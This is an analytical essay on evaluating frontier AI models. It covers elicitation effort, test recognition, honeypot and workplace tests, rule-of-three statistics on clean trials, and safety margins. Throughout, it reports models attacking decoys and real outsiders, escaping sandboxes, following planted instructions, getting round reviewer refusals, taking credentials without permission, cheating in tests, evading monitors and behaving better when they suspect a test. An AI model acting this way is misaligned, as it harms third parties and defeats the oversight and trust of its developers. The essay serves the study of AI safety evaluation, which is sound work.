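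Under the Code, testing teams should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineers to find the bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. For most risks, the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period. According to OpenAI, the AI Security Institute, an outside tester, noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis of how well people can monitor Astra's reasoning.

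Companies' disclosures by late 2025 fell well short of these requirements. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compared the public reports of eight developers with the Code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described at least some of their methods, including 12 attempts per task in some of OpenAI's hacking tests and between 10 and 50 in Google DeepMind's. OpenAI didn't always make clear which methods it had used in which tests. The institute found no mention of elicitation for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Those companies may have done more than they reported, but readers can't judge how much weight to give their models' failures.

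### When to stop

If the standard is to match a likely attacker, testers first have to decide who that is. The AI Security Institute points out that attackers differ in elicitation skill, knowledge of the field and how much computing power they can afford. The Code's glossary describes one kind of attacker, a group comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend on an operation. The Code's rule on elicitation doesn't refer to this group, but a description like that would give testers a budget to match.

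Such a group could do a lot with its money. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, or less than €1 million for a model that cost €100 million to train. The group would still need the model's weights or a service that let it fine-tune the model. That is why it matters that OpenAI ties fine-tuning to the access it expects attackers to have, while Anthropic's 2025 policy told testers to allow for theft of the weights.

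Testers can also give themselves better access than most attackers will have. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that this may justify relying on the testers' failure when the danger is misuse. If experts fail with a fine-tuned model that never refuses, a member of the public using a monitored chatbot will probably fail too. But the testers are a small team with a deadline, while the public may include thousands of people with months to experiment.

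Another approach is to stop when extra effort no longer improves the results. Testers can plot the success rate against tokens used and see where the curve flattens. If it is still rising when the test ends, they have measured only part of what the model can do. A flat curve is better evidence, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that time limits, step limits or poor handling of the model's memory can flatten it artificially. The curve may also be flat for one method when another would still improve the results. Spreading the same tokens over many separate attempts worked best on question-and-answer benchmarks and worst on tasks where the model works in a lasting environment, such as a computer system.

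Testers can combine the two approaches. Suppose the expected attackers can afford 10 million tokens per task. If the curve is flat from 2 million onwards, buying more tokens won't help those attackers, and the testers can move on to other methods. If the curve is still rising at 10 million, the score at that point is the relevant one for now, but it could rise if attackers have more money or tokens get cheaper.

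Some people may object that whatever testers have tried, someone might later find a better prompt or scaffold, so any failure by the model can be blamed on too little effort. A developer that had to rule out every possible technique would never finish, and it would have little reason to test if no result could count in its favour.

For misuse, the developer needs to know what attackers are likely to get out of the model before the next round of tests, which is a much narrower question than the limit of what the model can do. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a new assessment after six months of progress in elicitation, and a forecast of how much the results would rise in the meantime as techniques improved. OpenAI likewise says it will reassess its tests as techniques improve. A developer can also leave a safety margin for whatever its testers missed.

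These replies assume that the developer can still act when a better technique appears. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can add safeguards or withdraw the model. But it can't take back weights it has published, so its tests have to hold up against techniques that don't exist yet. The same is true of a stolen model, and Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed for some improvement by thieves in the months after testing.

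The objection is harder to answer when the danger is that a model will cause harm on its own, because there is no human attacker whose resources testers could match. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers would have to get close to the "true limit" of the model's abilities, and that it is unclear how anyone could show that they had. They want developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate, and to have outside experts review the reasons for them. They think development should stop if the reasons aren't good enough. They also say that many of these assumptions can't yet be justified well, so under this rule a developer could no longer defend a potentially dangerous autonomous model simply by pointing to the tests it had failed.

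## When good behaviour in tests is an upper bound

A developer that can't show its model is incapable of serious harm may still argue that the model wouldn't choose to cause it. The evidence for this comes from propensity evaluations, and many evaluators assume that the model will be no more reliable in real use than in the test (*R* ≤ *r*).

One success proves that a model has an ability, but good behaviour in tests proves much less about how it will behave in use. A model that has kept to a restriction in a thousand trials may do worse in use, just as well, or better if the trials were unusually tempting. Evaluators who expect it to do worse have three main reasons: the model may recognise the test, the tests cover few situations, and training may have fitted the model to tests like these.

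### Six tests of the same two models

After one of its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a honeypot test, which uses a decoy to tempt an intruder. It took the hardest tasks from the ExploitGym hacking benchmark, in which a model has to break into an assigned target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. As the decoy, it hid a second flag in the systems around the test, which the model had no permission to attack. Reaching this flag took about as much work as solving one of the benchmark's easier problems. OpenAI wanted to know whether a model that kept failing at its assigned task would go after the decoy.

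With safeguards off and reasoning effort at its maximum, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked them, and it completed the assigned task in 1.3% of runs. Lack of skill is unlikely to explain the absence of attacks, since Astra is the better hacker of the two. But OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. The test used only two decoys, in one unusual kind of task.

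OpenAI's broader workplace tests put the model in realistic email, messaging, browsing, project management and sales software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely, but Astra still caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 3.4% of cases. Instructions about when to ask the user for approval lowered Astra's rate only to 3.0%, but lowered Sol's from 18.8% to 8.0%.

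The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) got a very different result. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, each starting after earlier attempts had failed. They recorded how often a model turned away from its assigned target and tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Sol | Astra |
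|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot (OpenAI) | Attacking a decoy | 55.4% | 0% |
| Denied request (OpenAI) | Retrying or getting round an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Message board (OpenAI) | Following improper instructions planted on the board | 52% | 0% |
| Warnings (OpenAI) | Looking for a way past a barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Workplace (OpenAI) | Causing an unintended outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
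| Hacking exercises (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Trying to deliver malicious code to outsiders | 7% | 32% |

Astra behaved better than Sol in all of OpenAI's tests and worse in UK AISI's, so even the ranking of the two models depends on the test.

### Recognising the test

Evaluation awareness makes a model look better than it is only if the model both suspects a test more often during tests than in real use and behaves better when it suspects one.

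Let *q* be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, and *q*′ the share of occasions in real use. Let *s* be its reliability when it is suspicious and *n* its reliability when it isn't. If test and use are otherwise alike, then:

*r* − *R* = (*q* − *q*′) × (*s* − *n*)

A model might suspect that it is being tested in 96% of test runs and never in use. If it always behaves well when suspicious and behaves well 90% of the time otherwise, it will misbehave in only 0.4% of test runs but 10% of the time in use. If suspicion makes the model careless instead, *s* is smaller than *n*, and the model behaves worse in tests than in use.

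The example is invented except for the 96% figure, which comes from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of cases in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

Astra voices suspicion less often, but more often than Sol. OpenAI took past coding tasks from its own staff, cut each conversation off partway, and had the two models continue it with simulated tools. Astra's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these runs and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original conversations was 0.76%, but several models had produced those, so the comparison is rough. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a rate of 50.6% for Astra at maximum reasoning effort in its own scenarios. Because awareness was so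 high and Apollo had only three days for its tests, it concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

These figures count only suspicions that a model writes down. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the policy think tank IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer tests (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%). A newer model can therefore voice suspicion less often even though it recognises more tests.

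There is less evidence about whether models behave better when they suspect a test, but most of it suggests that they do. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding it reduced such behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar pattern across models. In their hacking exercises, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code 60% of the time and voiced suspicion that it was in an alignment evaluation only 2% of the time. Its successors attacked far less often and were far more suspicious. The researchers couldn't tell whether the successors behaved better because of better training or because they spotted the test.

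OpenAI tried to separate the two explanations for Astra. When it looked only at simulated coding tasks in which neither model had voiced suspicion, Astra's advantage over Sol in avoiding serious misbehaviour was about as large as before. So voiced suspicion doesn't explain the improvement, though unvoiced suspicion might.

Researchers can also look inside the model for signs of awareness that it doesn't write down. cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's attempt to do this for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, internal readings connected awareness of a test to a choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, which is the term *s* − *n*, nobody can work out how far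 to discount the test results. If a model behaved the same way whether or not it suspected a test, the term would be zero and even a 96% rate of suspicion would not distort the results. Anthropic asks its models to behave this consistently, but that doesn't show that they do.

### Situations outside the tests

Even a short list of tests sets an upper bound on a model's worst-case reliability, which can't be higher than its reliability in the worst situation tested. If Astra attacks outsiders in 32% of one set of simulated exercises, its worst-case reliability is at most 68%. The tests don't limit its average reliability in this way, because untested situations may be easier, and most ordinary work probably is.

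Evaluators who argue that a model will behave worse on average than it did in tests need some reason to think that the tests leave out the harder cases. Incidents on real systems can be such a reason. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error meant that they did. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published harmful software, which outside systems then installed.

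Anthropic's audits before release had found no sign of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never run a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. When it later simulated several incidents, Mythos 5's behaviour varied widely. The model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs in a simulation of its own incident, but never attacked in a simplified version of the Hugging Face break-in. If Anthropic had run only the second simulation before release, it would have seen no attacks.

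UK AISI had its own incident in July, during hacking tests in which it deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews) reported 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs across all seven models, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol.

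These incidents all happened during hacking exercises, so they are weak evidence of how a model would behave in ordinary work such as sorting invoices. Anthropic thinks the same misbehaviour is unlikely when the model hasn't been told to carry out a cyberattack. But in Anthropic's simulations of coding work that involved no hacking, Mythos 5 tried to escape its sandbox, the closed environment where it was supposed to stay, in about 60% of runs. Mythos 5.1, a later version, almost never did.

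However, counting real incidents doesn't give a reliable failure rate. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe as the first four, which involved only seven runs. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach an outsider, so dividing the incidents by all 481 million would make the failure rate look too low. An automated first scan for signs of internet access passed only 9.2 million transcripts on for closer review.

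A model can also behave well because it lacks the ability to misbehave. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 0% for trying to deliver malicious code in exercises run by Järviniemi and colleagues. In their written reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly described an attack as harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly described practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore attempt an attack if it faced fewer obstacles or became more skilled.

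### Training towards the test

Developers fix the failures they find, so after enough rounds of testing and repair, a model may behave better in the situations its developer tests than in those nobody has thought of. This resembles contamination in capability tests, and OpenAI also makes this comparison for models that reason about how they will be graded.

OpenAI's account of its training weakens this objection to the honeypot test. The company says that it didn't build honeypot training tasks to match the test, although its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It wrote the denied-request and warnings tests after Astra's training had finished. Astra's zero on denied requests therefore can't come from practice on that test, and is some evidence that the training carried over to a new situation. Now that OpenAI has published these tests, results from later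 models will be weaker evidence of this.

Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 shows how training can help and how tests can mislead. Anthropic trained one version with some early exercises in accepting failure, in which the task was impossible and the model was rewarded only for stopping, and another version without them. The second version did slightly worse on behaviour tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks that dropping the exercises was a mistake and probably made Mythos 5 more prone to misbehave.

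In a later experiment, Anthropic continued training from an intermediate copy of Mythos 5 with more exercises of this kind. It then scored how strongly the models twisted evidence to justify carrying on with a task, from 1 (best) to 10. The copy with extra training averaged 2.8 and the released model averaged 4.1, a difference the earlier tests had missed. Anthropic had kept this test separate from training, so the improvement isn't just from practising it.

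Testers can miss misbehaviour that happens during a test. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an AI monitor searched records of hacking tests for actions that broke the rules or went outside the task. Every model analysed tried to cheat at least some of the time. The monitor may have missed some cases, so UK AISI treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds. Asking the models about their cheating didn't solve the problem, since they described it as wrong less than half the time.

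### Tests that make a model look worse

Some tests have the opposite problem. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Researchers later found that the trainers of another chimpanzee, Nim, had been unconsciously prompting him to make the right signs.

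Summerfield and colleagues think that AI researchers risk doing something similar with elaborate fictional scenarios. In one well-known test, a model blackmailed an employee after reading about his affair. The researchers had closed off other ways for it to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. The result shows that the model can produce blackmail, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would do so in a less contrived setting. A model may also be playing the part that the scenario seems to call for, and it wouldn't necessarily behave the same way outside that role.

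They also want better controls. Some tests tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down. If the model keeps working, it may want to survive, or it may be handling contradictory instructions badly. Researchers could check by giving it equally contradictory instructions about choosing between two desserts.

The newer tests address some of this criticism. OpenAI modelled the honeypot on a real break-in that had happened during the same kind of task, so the scenario isn't far-fetched. Both models also faced the same honeypot, so the scenario alone can't explain why Sol attacked and Astra didn't. Apollo included a control in a task where the model labelled data for research. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, but in none of the 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do.

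But the objection about frequency still applies. OpenAI chose the hardest hacking tasks because they would tempt a model to cheat, and said in its first account of the test that the figures don't describe normal use. Simulations of the summer's incidents have the same limitation. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of UK AISI's simulated exercises, but took unsanctioned actions of any kind in only 21% of the institute's real runs in July. The two sets of tasks were different and 43 runs is a small sample, but the gap is what we'd expect if the simulations concentrated on the most tempting moments.

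A model may also misbehave because it thinks the situation isn't real. In 89% of UK AISI's simulated exercises, Astra's written reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol. Astra was right. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the target is fake, its 32% rate overstates the danger to real targets. This might also explain why it did worse than Sol in this test.

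Vague instructions contributed too. In an earlier round of similar tests, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Clearer instructions would therefore have prevented most of the failures in that round, though many users don't write instructions that carefully.

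Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to count misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model's output describes its surroundings as simulated. In the real incidents, models' outputs described real people and systems this way. A simulated setting makes misbehaviour less worrying only if the model can recognise a real one.

The researchers recreated the moment before Mythos 5's attack in July and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. With around four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs after the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack.

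So an honest mistake about the setting can't fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour. The same experiment is less informative about Astra. The researchers left it out of their main analysis because it was so often convinced that it was in a simulation.

### Which tests support which reading

We can put all of this into the same form as the equation for capability scores. Let *a* be everything that makes a model look better in a test than in use, such as recognising the test, training on similar ones, and misbehaviour that testers miss. Let *h* be everything that makes it look worse, such as unusually tempting tasks, role-play, and carelessness in a setting it thinks is fake. Then:

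*r* = *R* + *a* − *h*

The score is an upper bound on reliability when *a* ≥ *h* and a lower bound when *a* ≤ *h*. Which bound applies also depends on the kind of use, since a test that is harder than office work may be easier than a real hacking job.

| Test design | How to read the reliability score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks that the model recognises as a test of its behaviour, or has trained on | Upper bound, if recognition makes it more careful |
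| Harder tasks than in the intended use, which the model doesn't recognise or train on, with thorough checks for misbehaviour | Lower bound for that use |
| Hard tasks that the model recognises as a test, or thinks are fake | Neither, unless testers can measure the effect on its behaviour |
| Replays of a representative sample of real work | Neither; it is an estimate, which may be too high or too low |

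Sol's honeypot result is probably a lower bound on its reliability in ordinary work. Sol avoided the decoys in 44.6% of runs, under pressure that few users would create. It will almost certainly misbehave less often in use than it did in the test, contrary to the common assumption that a model will misbehave at least as often. The 55.4% failure rate is a warning about difficult hacking tasks with easy targets nearby, where OpenAI had already seen a real incident.

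Astra's perfect score is a useless upper bound on its reliability, because no model can be more than 100% reliable. The score would be reassuring only if it were a lower bound, which OpenAI can't establish. Both models reasoned about the test itself much more often in the honeypot exercises than in simulated deployment. Astra's reasoning about the test was largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible. A model that thinks its task is impossible may also guess that someone is testing how it responds.

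The workplace tests come closer to a useful lower bound on good behaviour. OpenAI designed them to be harder than normal office work, so Astra's 3.4% failure rate may well overstate how often it would fail in that work. This assumes that Astra was not more careful because it recognised the tests.

Making tests harder to recognise would help, and testers have made some progress. UK AISI built a simulation of a coding assistant at work inside an AI company, which substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. OpenAI checked its replays of staff coding tasks by asking another model to pick out the real record from a pair. For replays with Astra, the judge wrongly chose the replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. The replays are therefore fairly realistic, but most contain ordinary work with little temptation. Honeypots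 are more tempting but easier to recognise. To get a lower bound on reliability in dangerous situations, testers would need tasks that are both tempting and convincing, run on systems where a model that fails can't hurt anyone.

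## What a run of clean tests can show

A model can pass a realistic, tempting test every time and still have a true failure rate above zero. A model that fails on average once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 of them without a failure. But a clean record does put an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit is easy to calculate.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that the model fails on any one trial, and suppose that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

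(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Doctors have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, or who haven't yet had a disaster themselves. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without monitors. After 100 patients with no harm to any of them, the upper bound on the risk is still about 3%.

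The 3% upper bound means that if the true rate of harm were any higher, a run of 100 patients without harm would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3%. Nor is it an estimate of the rate, which may well be zero.

### 54,218 simulated tasks

OpenAI also used its replays of staff coding tasks to estimate how often Astra would misbehave inside the company. An AI monitor graded Astra's turn in each of 54,218 tasks on a scale from 0 to 4. It graded no turn at level 4, which is for behaviour that looks like part of a broader misaligned plan.

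By the rule of three, the upper bound on Astra's rate of level 4 behaviour is 3/54,218, or about 1 in 18,000. If people gave Astra a million such tasks a day, the clean record would be compatible with about 55 of these events every day.

This assumes that the monitor catches every event. If it catches only a share *s* of real events, the test limits *p* × *s* instead of *p*, and the bound on *p* becomes 3/(*n* × *s*). If the monitor catches half of them, the bound doubles to about 1 in 9,000, or 110 events a day. If it catches none, the clean record gives no bound.

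OpenAI has little evidence about *s* at this level. The monitor has reported level 4 only by mistake or in artificial test cases. It relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information. When told to evade monitoring, Astra sometimes succeeded. More encouragingly, OpenAI said, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, that its internal monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. But this evidence covers only misbehaviour that people noticed, and a model with a hidden plan would presumably try to avoid being noticed.

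Sol also had no level 4 flags on the same tasks, even though it attacked the decoys in more than half of its honeypot runs. So the zeros don't distinguish the two models, but the less serious flags do:

| Severity | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 or higher | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |

Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, without asking permission.

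If the two models had the same underlying rate of such behaviour, a gap as wide as 34 against 73 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. The improvement is therefore probably real, at least on this kind of work and as this monitor measures it, but it is much smaller than the improvement on the honeypot test. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, points out that Astra improved most in tests resembling the Hugging Face break-in and less in the more realistic tests. At a million tasks a day, Astra's rate would still produce about 630 level 3 flags.

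### Failures too rare to test for

The number of clean trials needed rises in proportion to the safety that a developer wants to show:

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures allowed at a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 54,218 | 1 in 18,000 | 55 a day |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 a day |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 every 2.7 years |

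If one trial fails, the bound rises from about 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*, and the developer needs about 4.7 million trials to show a failure rate below one in a million.

Software engineers faced the same problem when computers began to fly aircraft. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what testing could show about such a requirement. They considered an observer who starts with no beliefs about a program's reliability and then watches it run for *t* hours without failing. For this observer, there is only an even chance of another *t* hours without failure. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

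In the same year, Butler and Finelli, of NASA, came to a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would still wait 114 years.

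Fixing a fault may introduce a new one, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. Retraining an AI model is a much bigger change than most software repairs, so a clean test record for one version is weak evidence about the next.

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run many short tasks at once. Butler and Finelli found that testing was feasible for programs that handle few inputs in use and can be tested much faster than they normally run. OpenAI researchers have analysed about 1.3 million conversations for a study of simulated deployment, so three million trials is not an absurd number. The harder problem is choosing trials that reflect how people will use the model.

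### Why more trials don't fix the wrong trials

The bound from the rule of three applies to the pool of tasks that testers sampled from, so it holds for real use if they sampled at random from real use. Littlewood and Strigini made such sampling a condition of any prediction from testing, and noted that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

Suppose that 0.1% of real tasks are of a kind that the tests left out, perhaps because the model has a new tool. Let *w* be this share, *p*₁ the failure rate on the familiar tasks and *p*₂ the rate on the new ones. The overall rate is:

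(1 − *w*) × *p*₁ + *w* × *p*₂

More clean trials on familiar tasks lower the bound on *p*₁ but do not constrain *p*₂. In the worst case, the model fails at every new task, which would mean 1,000 failures a day out of a million tasks. A developer could not rule this out even after a billion clean trials on familiar tasks.

OpenAI's simulations reduce this problem by starting from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, July 2026) describes the method. The researchers replay conversations that people had with an earlier model to forecast how the new model will behave, then compare the forecast with the behaviour they measure after release.

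For 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The error arose mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one, so a larger sample would have made the forecast more precise without correcting it.

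OpenAI warns that its staff's coding tasks differ from those of outside customers, and treats the Astra simulation mainly as evidence about use within the company. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, another LessWrong post, goes further and objects to any general claim about alignment based on counts from mundane tasks. This objection seems right for claims about how Astra would behave with unusual power or opportunity, but it weakens less the narrower claim that Astra oversteps less often than Sol in everyday coding.

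The trials also have to be independent. If a model's behaviour depends on something that all the trials share, such as the absence of a certain tool, 54,218 trials may provide little more evidence than one. The model could pass them all and then fail repeatedly once it has the tool.

### Getting more from fewer trials

A record of passes and failures leaves out how likely each result was. When a model refuses a dangerous request, it may have had a one-in-a-hundred chance of complying or a one-in-a-billion chance, and the refusal looks the same either way.

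Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated this chance, which they called the elicitation probability, for each prompt instead of recording a single answer. They converted each probability *u* to a score, −log(−log *u*). The highest scores in a set of prompts tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

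The forecasting method was tested on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Of the forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Over a wider range of set sizes, forecasts for the single worst prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates matter more here because they make a developer overconfident. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way of scoring such methods that can penalise underestimates more heavily.

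A factor of ten is a wide margin, and a forecast based on ten prompts can change a lot if testers draw different ones. Jones and colleagues also did not forecast beyond a thousand times the number of prompts they had tested, and they assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompts after release. That assumption would be false if attackers adapted to the model.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a model is to give a harmful answer by sampling from an unsafe model, which gives harmful answers often, and correcting for how much less likely the tested model is to give each answer. With 500 samples, this method can estimate a chance of harm of around 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt. By the rule of three, 500 clean answers from the tested model would only show that the chance was below 0.6%, and showing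 that it was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

Both methods work best when rare failures are extreme versions of common ones. A model that behaves well until it gets a real opportunity to do harm might give no sign of this in its answers to ordinary prompts, leaving nothing to extrapolate from.

Developers can in principle combine test results with what they already knew about a model, but Littlewood and Strigini showed how strong their prior belief would have to be. Someone who can test for only a thousand hours, and wants a 50% chance of a million hours without failure, must more or less believe before testing that the system will run that long. A good track record doesn't justify such a strong belief. If a company's last five models all turned out safe, and we assume nothing else, the chance that the next one will be safe is (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%. Even to get that figure, we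 have to assume that the new model is the same sort of thing as the old ones.

Gradual deployment avoids some of these difficulties because the trials are real use. A developer releases the model to a small group, monitors it, and expands access if nothing goes wrong. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumption of no prior beliefs, after *n* clean tasks the chance of at least one failure in the next *m* is *m*/(*n* + *m*). After a million clean tasks, the chance is about 9% for the next 100,000 and 91% for the next 10 million, which is a reason to expand in small steps.

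OpenAI used Astra under restrictions inside the company before giving more of its staff access. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, with no real conversation reaching the highest severity level. If the number was 20 million and the monitor missed nothing, the upper bound on the rate of such conversations would be about 1 in 7 million for the mix of models and tasks in that period. But gradual deployment only helps if the developer can survive the first failure and learn from it, so it can't show that a model is safe from a catastrophe that would happen once.

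### What one success settles

Astra's attack on the official browser release showed that it could break into that browser. No number of clean runs could prove that Astra would never attack a system without permission, because it might do so on the next run.

The same contrast exists within each kind of test, since one unauthorised attack shows that a model sometimes attacks without permission. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a run of failures may prove about capability. Testers split a dangerous task into four steps and start the model at each step ten times. It fails all 40 times. The testers want to be 97.5% confident that the model has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task in real use. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning of the task, the 40 failures justify that confidence for 169 attempts at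 individual steps. If the model keeps the steps it has finished, they justify it for only 10. Both figures assume that the model is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test, which the 40 failures can't show.

A developer doesn't always need to show that a model will never misbehave. If a coding assistant can do nothing worse than waste an hour of someone's time, a failure rate below 1 in 18,000 is probably good enough. But if one failure could kill thousands of people, even three million clean trials would leave too much risk for a model that performs a million tasks a day. The developer would need other evidence, such as proof that the model lacks the means to cause that harm.

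## Safety margins between the test and the danger

Even a thorough test shows only what one team could get a model to do at the time. The developer needs to know whether that model, or an improved version, could become dangerous before the next test. New safeguards might take months to build, so a developer that waited for a test result to reach the dangerous level would probably act too late. Frameworks therefore set the threshold for action below that level.

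### The parts of a margin

Here is an invented example. A model becomes dangerous when someone can get 80 points out of 100 from it on a certain test. The developer has to allow for three things:

| Part of the margin | Why the score may understate the danger | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation gap | Better prompts and tools would raise the score | 10 |
| Progress before the next test | Models improve by 1.5 points a month, and the next test is in six months | 9 |
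| Measurement error | The model may have been unlucky with the questions | 4 |

The alarm therefore has to go off at:

80 − 10 − 9 − 4 = 57

A model that scores 57 may have a true score of 61 and have scored lower by chance. Someone with better tools could get it to score 71, and six months of progress would raise that to 80.

The developer can shrink each part of the margin in a different way. Testing every three months would halve the allowance for progress and raise the alarm threshold to 61.5. More effort at elicitation would narrow the gap, and more questions would reduce the measurement error. With about 400 questions, a model scoring near 57% has a one-in-twenty chance of losing 4 points or more to bad luck. With 60 questions, as in OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge, the corresponding loss is more than 10 points.

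The sum leaves out the time it takes to respond. A model that scores just under 57 doesn't set off the alarm, but it could be close to dangerous by the next test. If new safeguards take two months to build, the developer should allow another 3 points and set the alarm at 54. The alarm should be lower if the 10 and the 9 are only best guesses, since each is then about as likely to be too low as too high. But if the developer assumes the worst for every estimate at once, even harmless models will set off the alarm.

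### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic measured the margin in computing power instead of points. It used effective compute, which is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally good model without any improvements in training methods. The company meant its tests to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a sixth of the level of concern. It would test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, even during training, and at least every three months.

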